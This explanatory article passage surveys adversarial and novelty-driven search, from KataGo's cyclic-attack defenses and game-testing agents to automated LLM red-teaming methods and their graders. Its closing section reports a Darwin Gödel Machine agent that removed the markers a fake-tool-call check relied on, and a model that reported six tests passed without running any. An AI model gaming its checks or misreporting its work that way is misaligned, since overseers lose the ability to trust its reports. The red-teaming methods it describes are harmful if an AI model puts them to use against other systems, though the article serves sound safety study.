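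This weakness also involves rarity. In the same forum discussion, the developer explains that the shape is fairly common in real games but usually harmless. The rule against repetition almost never affects the right move in these positions, and the network's estimates don't change when the rule does. A strategy can therefore be familiar in all but one respect and still be in the uncovered region. The gift attack was less effective when KataGo searched more, because the blind spot was only two or three moves deep.

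The second defense was an arms race in which Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. With enough search, each new KataGo could typically beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42 percent of games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits. All the adversaries used rings, which varied in size, position and surrounding stones in ways a human would find easy to handle. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made attacks trained with so little computation much less effective against a longer search.

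For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that it combines information from small neighboring patches of the board, and some people suspected that this kept it from following a large ring. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program still lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained cyclic adversary. They think self-play training itself is a likely cause of the weakness, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never explore such positions.

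Updating the safeguard helped against earlier attacks. Across the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But the defenses covered only particular versions of the cyclic attack, and slightly different versions kept appearing that they did not cover. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar exchange between AI agents attacking and defending robots, where some classes of attack also remained unsolved.

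None of the Go adversaries was rewarded for differing from earlier ones. KataGo's developer points out that training does little to push an adversary toward a second exploit once it has one that works, so each adversary probably finds only one or two of many. To encourage variety, Tseng and colleagues started some adversaries, including the one that found the gift attack, from an early stage of training, before they had learned to use rings. A reward for novelty might reveal more kinds of weakness, which would help whichever side ran the search first, attacker or defender.

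The most recent KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so they don't show how well the current one would resist a newly trained adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack as an example of how a leading program can lose to a player who isn't good at the game. KataGo remains exceptionally strong in ordinary play. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and many had thought that winning even one game would be a success. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory. He needed a two-stone head start to win by playing well, whereas a much weaker player had once won with the cyclic attack after giving KataGo nine stones.

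### Exploiters inside the training process

Some training methods defend a program against exploits by searching for them during training. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents with three roles, which Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) describe in *Minimax Exploiter*. The main agent trains to play well against every opponent. It plays mostly against past versions of itself and other agents in the league, and it more often faces the opponents that beat it. A main exploiter plays only against the latest main agent and looks for any way to beat it, however narrow. A league exploiter looks for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

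When an exploiter learns a winning strategy, the league adds it to the main agent's pool of opponents. The strategy is then no longer rare in training, and the main agent has to learn to defend against it. In the patrol game, this would mean paying someone to search for unprotected storerooms and recording their successful break-ins in the log.

Bairamian and colleagues report that exploiters find it increasingly hard to find counter-strategies as training goes on. Easy exploits therefore appear to become scarcer, which is evidence against the idea that competition must keep driving strategies into uncovered territory. But the exploiters may also have got stuck. In the nine-round Go experiment, three of the adversaries did poorly against the KataGo version they had trained against, which made those versions look robust. The ninth adversary then beat every version, even at high visit counts,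 so Tseng and colleagues think the three adversaries had failed to find the weaknesses.

Leagues also require a lot of computing power. Bairamian and colleagues report that training AlphaStar took 44 days on about 500,000 processors and 3,000 graphics chips. To speed up the search, they give exploiters an extra reward for reaching positions where the main agent's own estimate of its prospects is low. In tic-tac-toe and Connect 4, exploiters with this reward learned much faster than ordinary ones.

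The method should work well when the main agent's estimate of its chance of winning falls as its position worsens. It would probably work less well for the cyclic attack, because KataGo's estimate stayed above 99 percent while the trap closed. An exploiter that followed that estimate would get no sign that it should continue. Bairamian and colleagues recognize that the opponent's estimates may be inaccurate and give them only a small weight alongside the result of the game, so the exploiter could still learn from an unexpected win. In the published Go experiments, nobody has tested whether a league would have protected KataGo.

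### Rewarding defenders for diversity

Researchers measure how open a strategy is to attack by its exploitability. For each player, they work out how much that player could gain by switching to the best possible response while the others carry on as before, then add up the gains. For a combination of strategies π,

Exploitability(π) = Σᵢ [Gᵢ(best response of i, π₋ᵢ) − Gᵢ(π)]

Here Gᵢ is player i's expected payoff and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. At a Nash equilibrium the sum is zero.

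In the patrol game, let a successful attack be worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the guard. If both go to A 90 percent of the time and B otherwise, attacks succeed 18 percent of the time. The attacker could raise this to 90 percent by always choosing B, a gain of 0.72. The guard could lower it to 10 percent by always choosing A, a gain of 0.08. The exploitability is the sum of these gains, 0.80. If both sides split their nights evenly between A and B, it is zero. But if the attacker can also choose the storeroom C, which the guard never visits, the attacker can gain 0.5 by going there, and the exploitability of the same even split rises to 0.5.

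Even when a game's strategies can all be listed, training may never find some of them. Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) discuss a version of rock, paper, scissors with a fourth move in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*. The fourth move beats each of the other three but earns only 0.4 points, while an ordinary win earns 1. A program that always learns the best answer to its previous strategy will go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never find the fourth move, because each of those switches earns more than the fourth move would.

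Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, reduce this problem by keeping a population of strategies. The program works out the equilibrium mixture of the current population, trains a new strategy that does well against that mixture, adds it to the population, and repeats. Against an even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, each of the three earns zero on average and the fourth move earns 0.4, so PSRO would find the fourth move. But in more complicated games, it can still keep rediscovering strategies already in the population.

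Perez Nieves and colleagues add a reward for diversity. Each strategy has a row in a table M that records its results against different opponents, and their measure is

Diversity = Tr(I − (MMᵀ + I)⁻¹)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and I is the identity matrix. Suppose the population has one strategy, which scores 1 against the first of two opponents and 0 against the second. Its diversity is 0.5. Adding a strategy with the same results raises this to 0.67, while adding one that scores 0 against the first and 1 against the second raises it to 1. Unlike a novelty score based on appearance, this measure rewards a strategy for succeeding and failing against different opponents than the others do.

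They tested the method on tables of results from 28 games, including Go and StarCraft. It did at least as well as earlier PSRO methods and reached almost zero exploitability in nearly all of them. For StarCraft, it needed fewer than 50 of the 888 available agents. This is good evidence that rewarding difference can close gaps that ordinary competition leaves open. But the tables contain only strategies that someone had already found, so a table of ordinary Go programs without a cyclic adversary could make KataGo look almost unexploitable. The method also solved a game with infinitely many strategies almost perfectly, although that game, seven peaks on a plane, is much simpler than Go.

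*Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) also rewards new behavior directly. One of its bonuses uses the same technique as random network distillation to give players more reward for entering unfamiliar situations. Combined with a reward for new results against opponents, this bonus produced the lowest exploitability of the methods compared in two simple games. In simulated soccer, the paper's population of players had the largest goal difference against opponents of various strengths. The curiosity bonus that drew video game agents toward hazards thus helped produce players that were harder to exploit, because it exposed the population to unfamiliar play during training.

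Something similar works for language models, although the gains depend on what the attacker explores during training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained one model to write prompts that elicit harmful answers and another to resist them. PAIR and TAP, two automated attacks that write readable prompts, succeeded 45.0 and 48.8 percent of the time against the original model, but only 7.2 and 10.0 percent against the trained one. The researchers had focused their defense on readable prompts. A third attack, GCG, adds strings of characters that usually make no sense to a reader. Its success rate fell from 61.6 to 25.3 percent, but an earlier training method had already reduced it to 23.4 percent.

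## Using novelty to find failures on purpose

Some testers reward novelty in their searches so that the searches will end up where safeguards fail, which is the outcome operators of monitored systems fear. They can run the same search on the same target with and without that reward and compare the failures each run finds. Their experiments are therefore the closest thing to a controlled test of whether novelty leads a search into monitoring gaps.

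### Curious agents in video games

A large video game has more walls to slip through and ledges to get stuck on than human testers can check. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, sent 320 agents into a map 500 meters square, with climbable walls, elevators and difficult jumps. The agents had no opponents and no points to win. Their reward for reaching a position depended only on how often the group had been there before:

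reward = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

Here N is the number of visits to that position, and any point within 5 meters of a recorded position counts as the same position. The reward starts at about 0.5 and falls to zero by the 500th visit.

The agents reached 90 percent of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas, even though they could also restart from rarely visited positions. The curious agents found bugs the researchers had planted, such as a section of wall that characters could walk through, and some that nobody had planted. In one place, agents got stuck between two objects until the simulated physics threw them into the sky and out of the map. In another, they climbed a corner with a slightly wrong slope and bypassed an elevator.

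Random movement is a weak baseline because it hardly gets anywhere. A later experiment from the same company, Electronic Arts, used a better one. In *CCPT*, Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues (2022) planted bugs around a similar map and recorded six demonstrations of the intended route to each of four places. They trained some agents to imitate these routes, some with the curiosity bonus from random network distillation, and some with a mixture. In their own method, they drew a random number α between 0 and 1 at the start of each game, then gave curiosity weight α and imitation weight 1 − α.

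| Reward | Different states visited, millions | Bugs reached | Bugs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed, equal mixture | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Mixture that varies between games | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Curiosity only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

Curiosity alone visited almost three times as many states as imitation alone and reached ten times as many bugs. This fits the idea that novelty and safeguard error are correlated, since the intended routes are the ones designers check. But the researchers chose where to put the bugs, and one map with a handful of bugs can't show how strong the relationship is in general. Curiosity alone also visited more states than the varying mixture but reached fewer bugs.

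The last column measures whether the program could recognize a bug after an agent had reached it. The program averaged the curiosity bonus along each route that had reached its destination in games with α of at least 0.5, and flagged the routes with high averages. Routes close to the demonstrations had low averages because the agents had practiced them so often. Without demonstrations, this contrast was missing, and the program failed to flag seven of the ten bugs that curiosity reached. Searching for novelty can therefore lead agents into uncovered territory without anybody noticing, unless there is also a record of normal behavior.

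### Ten ways past a goalie

A bug hunter may want only the unusual behavior that succeeds. In the ice hockey game *NHL 26*, for example, testers look for tricks that beat the computer-controlled goalie too reliably. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find such tricks using the same controls as a human player.

They first ran ordinary reinforcement learning 20 times, each from a different random start. Nine runs settled on a snapshot from the left of the goal and eleven on a backhand shot from the right. To find a third strategy this way, the developers would first have had to fix the goalie's response to these two.

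Their own method trains one agent after another. After each agent learns to score, the program records its most common type of shot and its average shooting position over 100 goals. Later agents get no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within 2 meters of that position. Ten agents trained this way found ten strategies, including the two from the ordinary runs. Withholding reward for repeated strategies doesn't guarantee that the goalie has eight more weaknesses, so the result is evidence about the goalie.

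Six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The researchers used an outdated version of the game in which these exploits still worked. They don't report any exploit that the human testers had missed, and people still had to decide which strategies were exploits and which were good hockey. Later agents also succeeded less often. In a series of 30 agents, all of the first ten found a strategy that scored at least 10 percent of the time, but only three of the last eleven did.

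The search also found gaps in the rule against repetition, which was itself a safeguard. Some agents learned to score without taking a shot. At first the program recorded a strategy only when an agent shot the puck, so it kept no record of these goals and could not stop rewarding them. Another agent alternated between two shooting positions. About a third of its shots were more than 2 meters from the average position, so later agents could still earn rewards for repeating them.

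### Why attackers repeat themselves

Developers of language models do much of their testing by red-teaming, or deliberately searching for inputs that make a system fail. In the automated version, an attacker model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a classifier scores how harmful each answer is. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those whose answers were scored as highly harmful.

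This reward is the same for a new success as for an old one. If one attack works 90 percent of the time and another works 89 percent, the attacker earns the most reward by always using the first. If they work equally well, the attacker still has no reason to use both, and training reinforces whichever it happened to find first.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs, defining diversity as the average distance in meaning between attacks that pursue the same harmful request. After 24 updates, the attackers had kept 63, 61 and 63 percent of the diversity they had before training. Meanwhile, the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity rose by 41 and 66 percent before it fell, perhaps because the attackers were still trying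 things out. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the final figures a little less certain.

In these runs, the target was also learning to refuse the attacks that had worked, so the attackers might have narrowed because they had fewer options left. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava's follow-up, tested this by leaving the target unchanged. The attacker then narrowed faster, keeping 50 percent of its diversity after 12 updates, compared with 89 percent when the target was learning. A changing target apparently forces the attacker to keep varying its attacks for a while. Attacks that resembled an earlier success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than attacks that resembled an earlier failure, so staying close to past successes helps the attacker. Tava ran each condition only once and never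 rewarded the attacker for novelty, so these experiments identify a likely cause of the narrowing but don't test whether rewarding novelty would prevent it.

### The terms of a curious attacker's reward

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, did test it. Their attacker π writes a prompt x, the target replies with y, and training maximizes the average value of

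R(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₀ × log π(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x)

- R(y) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. Ordinary automated red-teaming uses this term and the next one.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from that of the model it started as. Subtracting it keeps the prompts close to natural language.
- −log π(x) is large when the attacker writes a prompt that it considered unlikely. This rewards randomness.
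- B₁(x) is higher when the prompt shares fewer sequences of words with the attacker's earlier prompts.
- B₂(x) is higher when its meaning differs more from theirs, according to a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers.

The last two terms act as a novelty score, and the earlier prompts are the archive. The weights β, λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. Hong and colleagues gave both novelty terms a weight of 1 and the randomness term a weight of 0.01. In some experiments they also added a penalty for gibberish.

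When the target continued movie reviews, the curious attacker drew toxic replies about as often as an ordinary one but used much more varied prompts. When the target followed instructions, the curious attacker also succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helps there because effective prompts are harder to find.

Making the attacker more random was a poor substitute. The randomness term by itself improved diversity only slightly, and an attacker that chose its words much more randomly still produced less varied prompts than the curious one. A stronger penalty for straying from the original model gave more variety but fewer successes. The curious attacker presumably does better because it has an archive of what it has already tried, which a random attacker lacks.

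However, the reward averages a new prompt's similarity over all earlier ones, so a single repetition hardly matters once the archive is large. Suppose the archive holds 1,000 prompts that have nothing in common with a certain unusual prompt, and the attacker then writes that prompt 16 times. Its average similarity to the archive is only 16/1,016, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the attacker can keep repeating it and still earn almost the full reward. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, observed this kind of repetition and compared each prompt with only its 16 nearest neighbors. The repeated prompt's similarity would then be 1, and it would earn no novelty reward.

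They also stopped maximizing toxicity and instead required the attacker to keep its average toxicity score above a threshold. Exceeding the threshold earns no extra reward, so the attacker can optimize for variety. This resembles the economists' advice to weaken an incentive when it covers only part of what matters.

### OpenAI's two steps

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe an OpenAI method that introduces some of the variety in its attacks before training begins. A language model first writes a long list of different goals for the attacker, each with a yes-or-no question for grading whether the target did what the attacker wanted. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to achieve these goals.

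The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and sees its earlier ones. Its reward is the product of four scores, for success, similarity to an example of the goal, difference from its earlier attempts, and brevity, so a high success score can't make up for repetitive attacks. Beutel and colleagues included brevity because the attacker had learned to make its attacks look more diverse by adding arbitrary text.

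They also noticed that attacks on different topics often used the same trick. To discourage this, one version removes the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflects its topic and compares only what is left, which they call style.

The table gives results from both studies. "Curiosity" is the method from Hong and colleagues, and higher numbers mean more diversity. The studies used different targets, graders and scales, so the numbers can only be compared within a study.

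| Attacker | Reward for novelty | Success, % | Diversity of meaning | Diversity of wording or style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zhao and colleagues (wording)* | | | | |
| Plain reinforcement learning | No | 88.5 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Curiosity | Yes | 86.8 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbors and threshold | Yes | 86.9 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| *Beutel and colleagues (style)* | | | | |
| Prompting with one example, no training | No | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
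| Plain reinforcement learning | No | 96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | Yes | 69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | No | 89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, several attempts | Yes | 86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, several attempts, style only | Yes | 79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

In both studies, rewarding novelty made the attacks more varied but not more successful. Zhao and colleagues found almost no change in the success rate. Beutel and colleagues found lower success rates, although the figure for curiosity is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across three runs. The reward for success mattered far more. Without training, attacks were diverse but only 1 percent succeeded, and plain reinforcement learning raised that to 96 percent.

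A successful attack is one that the target's safeguards failed to stop, so these figures are directly relevant to drift. The reward for success pushes the attacker toward attacks the safeguards miss, and the reward for novelty leads it to find a wider variety of them. The instruction-following tests by Hong and colleagues are an exception, because novelty also helped the attacker succeed in those tests. No attacker in these studies was rewarded for novelty alone, so the studies can't show how often such an attacker would succeed.

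The diversity scores also call for some caution. Beutel and colleagues found the curiosity method's attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite reasonable scores. They also tested attacks hidden in web pages and other material that the target reads. The three trained attackers succeeded in 32 to 42 percent of these attacks, and rewarding novelty made no clear difference to success or overall diversity.

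### Filling a map of attacks

Quality-diversity methods explicitly define what counts as variety. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies MAP-Elites to prompts. Its map has one axis for the type of harm and another for the style of attack, such as role play or slang. A language model rewrites existing prompts, and the program keeps the most effective one in each cell. People have to choose the axes and supply the first prompts.

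*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains attackers to fill such a map instead of rewriting prompts one by one. The map has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 types of harm and 11 styles. At each step, an attacker receives a cell to target. Its reward is the product of the probability that the reply belongs to the cell's type of harm, the probability that the prompt has the cell's style, and the reply's harm score. Values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would earn 0.36. Four attackers divide the styles among themselves, and the program periodically reassigns each style to an attacker that already tends to use it.

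They compared this with plain reinforcement learning and with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to use each attack in proportion to its reward. If three attacks have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a GFlowNet should use them 50, 33 and 17 percent of the time, whereas plain reinforcement learning would settle on the first. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) preserves diversity in the same way. Zhao and colleagues object that it gives an attacker no incentive to look for kinds of attack missing from its starting examples.

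The results below are for the target Llama-3.1-8B. The total score is the sum of the harm scores of the best attack in each filled cell, and the last column is that total divided by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Cells filled, % | Total score | Average per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | 60 | 52.2 | 0.56 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58 | 64.2 | 0.72 |
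| GFlowNet | 74 | 80.2 | 0.70 |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96 | 102.2 | 0.69 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40 | 32.1 | 0.52 |

Plain reinforcement learning improved the attacks but filled slightly fewer cells than the attacker it started from. With two other targets, the share of filled cells fell from 69 to 58 percent and from 73 to 68 percent. Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming filled almost the whole map, and its attacks were nearly as strong on average as those from plain reinforcement learning. The comparison puts Rainbow Teaming at a disadvantage because it began with the original benchmark prompts, while the trained attackers had learned from an improved set.

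A full map also shows only that the target has a weakness of each listed kind. Someone had to choose the 14 harms and 11 styles beforehand, and if they missed a kind of attack, the map won't have an empty cell for it.

Variety can also come from the attacker's instructions instead of its reward. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had a language model list specific examples of each harmful goal and ways to disguise a request, then built varied instructions for the attacker from these lists. The reward depended only on whether an attack was properly formatted and whether it succeeded.

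### Fooling the grader

All these success rates depend on automated graders. An attacker earns the same reward whether the target misbehaves or the grader mistakes a harmless reply for a harmful one. Beutel and colleagues call this an open problem.

Even a fairly accurate grader can report mostly false failures when real ones are rare. Suppose the target fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1 percent of harmless replies. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 100 real failures and 999 harmless replies, so about 91 percent of the reported failures would be false. An attacker trained on these reports would look for more false alarms as well as more real failures.

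Something like this probably happened when Hong and colleagues attacked a version of LLaMA2 that its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies. They found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier considered toxic. Sixteen people who tried to provoke the model for five minutes each found none. But several of the published replies look harmless. In one, the model politely explains that the user can't become a doctor because the user is a language model. The reply is absurd but doesn't seem toxic, yet the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 94 percent. Some of the 196 are therefore probably classifier errors, but the paper doesn't say how many.

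Regrading attacks with a second classifier can expose part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues did this with a classifier that the attackers had never trained against. The success rate of plain reinforcement learning fell sharply, while attackers that only had to reach a moderate threshold lost much less. This suggests that maximizing the score leads an attacker to exploit its grader's quirks. Wang and colleagues' method stayed ahead under a new judge, but that judge only relabeled the styles. The harm scores still came from the classifier that had rewarded the attackers in training.

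Padmakumar and colleagues separated training from testing more thoroughly. They trained the attacker with rewards based on a language model's judgment, then tested it on new goals using separate detectors from a public testing tool. The trained attacker still did better than the untrained model, so it had learned something more general than how to score well with one grader.

Graders also limit what a search can find. When Zhao and colleagues switched to a classifier that recognizes more kinds of harm, their attacker found attacks related to cybersecurity for the first time. The plain and curious attackers did not find them, even with the new classifier. Finding this kind of failure apparently required both a search that kept trying new kinds of attacks and a grader that could recognize the failure.

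A grader with two parts can also fail when attackers ignore one of them. In the jailbreak tests by Beutel and colleagues, the reward averaged a general harm score with a score on a question specific to each goal, and the attackers mostly ignored the specific question. On that question alone, the attacker with varied goals succeeded only 15 percent of the time, and those that also made several attempts succeeded only 3 percent of the time.

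### Retraining on what the search found

Finding failures makes a system safer only if fixing them also prevents similar failures that the search missed. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small language model. They paired each successful attack with a refusal, mixed these examples with twice as many ordinary instructions, and trained the model on the result. They then tested the model on three public collections of harmful prompts that their attackers had not written.

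Retraining made the model safer on these outside prompts and generally preserved its scores on four tests of ordinary ability. Attacks from the paper's own method helped most, followed by those from the curiosity method and then those from plain reinforcement learning. This is the best evidence here that novelty helps fix failures as well as find them. But the target was a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the test prompts came from public collections, which do not adapt to a defense.

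An attacker that keeps learning is a harder test. In Tava's first experiment, the target trained on successful attacks after every second update of the attacker, 12 times in all. The attacker's success rate against the latest version of the target still rose from about 4 percent in the first three updates to about 40 percent in the last three. Each round of the target's training used at most 64 successful attacks, so a more thorough defender might have kept up. The training did little harm to ordinary use, raising the refusal rate on harmless requests by at most 3.6 percentage points. Similarly, when KataGo was repeatedly retrained, each version resisted the earlier attacks better than the next new one.

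It can even be hard to tell whether a known failure is gone. Fuchs and colleagues ran their hockey search twice on the same version of the game, and each run found a strategy that the other missed. If a developer changes the goalie and the next run doesn't find the old exploit, the fix may have worked, or the search may have missed it. Rerunning the old agents doesn't settle this either, because a slight change in the goalie's behavior can make them fail even if the weakness remains. The researchers recommend that a person try the old exploit by hand.

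### Estimating what remains undiscovered

When testers stop, they want to know how much they have missed. Software engineers get a partial answer from fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers are coverage-guided. Here "coverage" means the code that some test has run, not the reach of a safeguard. If an altered input makes the program run new code, the fuzzer saves that input and creates more from it. This is close to novelty search, where the behavior descriptor is the code that runs.

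The Good–Turing estimate uses the behaviors that testers have seen exactly once. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If f₁ behaviors have appeared exactly once in n trials, then

chance that the next trial shows something new ≈ f₁/n

With 20 such behaviors in 10,000 trials, the chance is about 20/10,000, or 0.2 percent.

To see why this works, suppose behavior i has probability pᵢ of appearing in a trial. The probability that it appears exactly once in n trials is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all behaviors gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the probability that behavior i is absent from the first n − 1 trials and appears in trial n. The sum is therefore the probability that trial n shows a new behavior, which is nearly the same as the probability for trial n + 1.

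The estimate doesn't measure how many behaviors remain or whether any of them are harmful. If a program has 2,000 rare behaviors, each with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given trial, about 20 of them should appear once each in 10,000 trials. The estimate would correctly put the chance of seeing something new in the next trial at about 0.2 percent, but about 1,980 behaviors would still be undiscovered.

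The estimate also assumes that each behavior has the same probability in every trial. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption whenever it saves an input and starts altering it, and so does an attacker that is still learning. If an attacker had narrowed to a single attack and repeated it 10,000 times, no behavior would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. That would be correct for the attacker's next attempt, but it would not measure the target's other weaknesses.

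Testers can satisfy the assumption by freezing the attacker after training and drawing a fresh sample of attacks from it. The result then applies only to that attacker. A person with a different approach may start with an attack that had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in the test.

The estimated chance of finding a new behavior also depends on what testers count as the same behavior. If they count every new wording of a prompt as a new behavior, nearly all of 10,000 prompts may appear only once, and the estimate will be close to 100 percent. If they sort the same prompts into the 154 cells of a map of attacks, the estimate may be close to zero.

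## AI systems that search without a fixed goal

Some AI systems search for better versions of themselves, or for discoveries that nobody specified in advance. Sheth and colleagues argue that such open-ended systems are especially hard to predict because they lack a fixed objective. An ordinary learning program tends toward whatever behavior earns reward. But the best-documented open-ended systems have a fixed score to improve, along with some pressure to explore, and in most of their recorded failures the system found a way to raise that score.

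### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. Its name comes partly from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible for real software, so the newer system tests its changes instead. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on safe open-ended AI, also worked on the system.

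A coding agent here is a language model plus a surrounding program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The language model stays the same throughout, and the agents change only the program around it. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains a single simple one.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
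3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The choice of parent depends on performance and on how little the system has explored an agent so far. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and has n working children, the weight is

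w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and the chance of being picked is proportional to w. An agent that solves 50 percent of its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves 40 percent and has no children has a weight of 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it only counts an agent's children and doesn't compare behavior. Suppose an agent scores 90 percent by cheating and has nine children that all copy the trick. The parent's weight falls to about 0.1, but each child has a weight of 0.98 because it has no children yet. Together, the ten cheating agents have about 18 times the weight of an honest agent that scores 50 percent and has no children. Novelty search would have given the copies low scores if its descriptor recorded the trick.

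After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real problems in Python software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score, so a system that always built on its current best agent might not have produced this one.

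Zhang and colleagues also tested three simpler versions. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench, % | Polyglot, % |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

Keeping an archive clearly seems to help, but there is less evidence for the exact size of the effect because the paper reports one score for each simpler version. One run of the full system on SWE-bench cost about $22,000.

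The gains also look real. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, although it had never practiced on that test. The model that proposed improvements could have cheated because it could see the hidden tests, but Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no agent with the answers built in. In its main runs, then, the system mostly did ordinary engineering.

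### The agent that removed the markers

In a side experiment in the same paper, the researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to evolve agents that didn't pretend to use their tools. The language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as plain text instead of running the command. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none.

The agents' code logged special markers whenever a tool really ran, to help detect invented results. A model that faked a tool call tended to imitate the log, including the markers, so a marker in the model's own text revealed the fake. Agents scored up to 1 point for avoiding fakes and, once they had done that, up to 2 for using tools in every call.

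One agent reached a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had replaced the markers that the check relied on with a different record of tool use, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The check could no longer detect invented results, and the model kept producing them. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool output from the text.

The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it, but they give no rates. Hiding the code apparently reduced cheating, but it could not protect a check that relied on something the agents controlled. The change may have started as an attempt to tidy the code, since a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a structured format. As with Ofria's organisms, selection could favor the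 change whether or not anything in the system intended to deceive.

The researchers could trace the trick because the system stores every agent's code and parentage. They had also prevented agents from changing the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive whole family lines are. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), another successor, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. If a safeguard is part of that procedure, the system can change it too.

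### Seven other loopholes

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a sequel to the collection that includes Ofria's experiment, adds 26 more stories of this kind. It shows where the gaps were, but it can't show how often such failures happen because, like the first collection, it selects for surprising stories.

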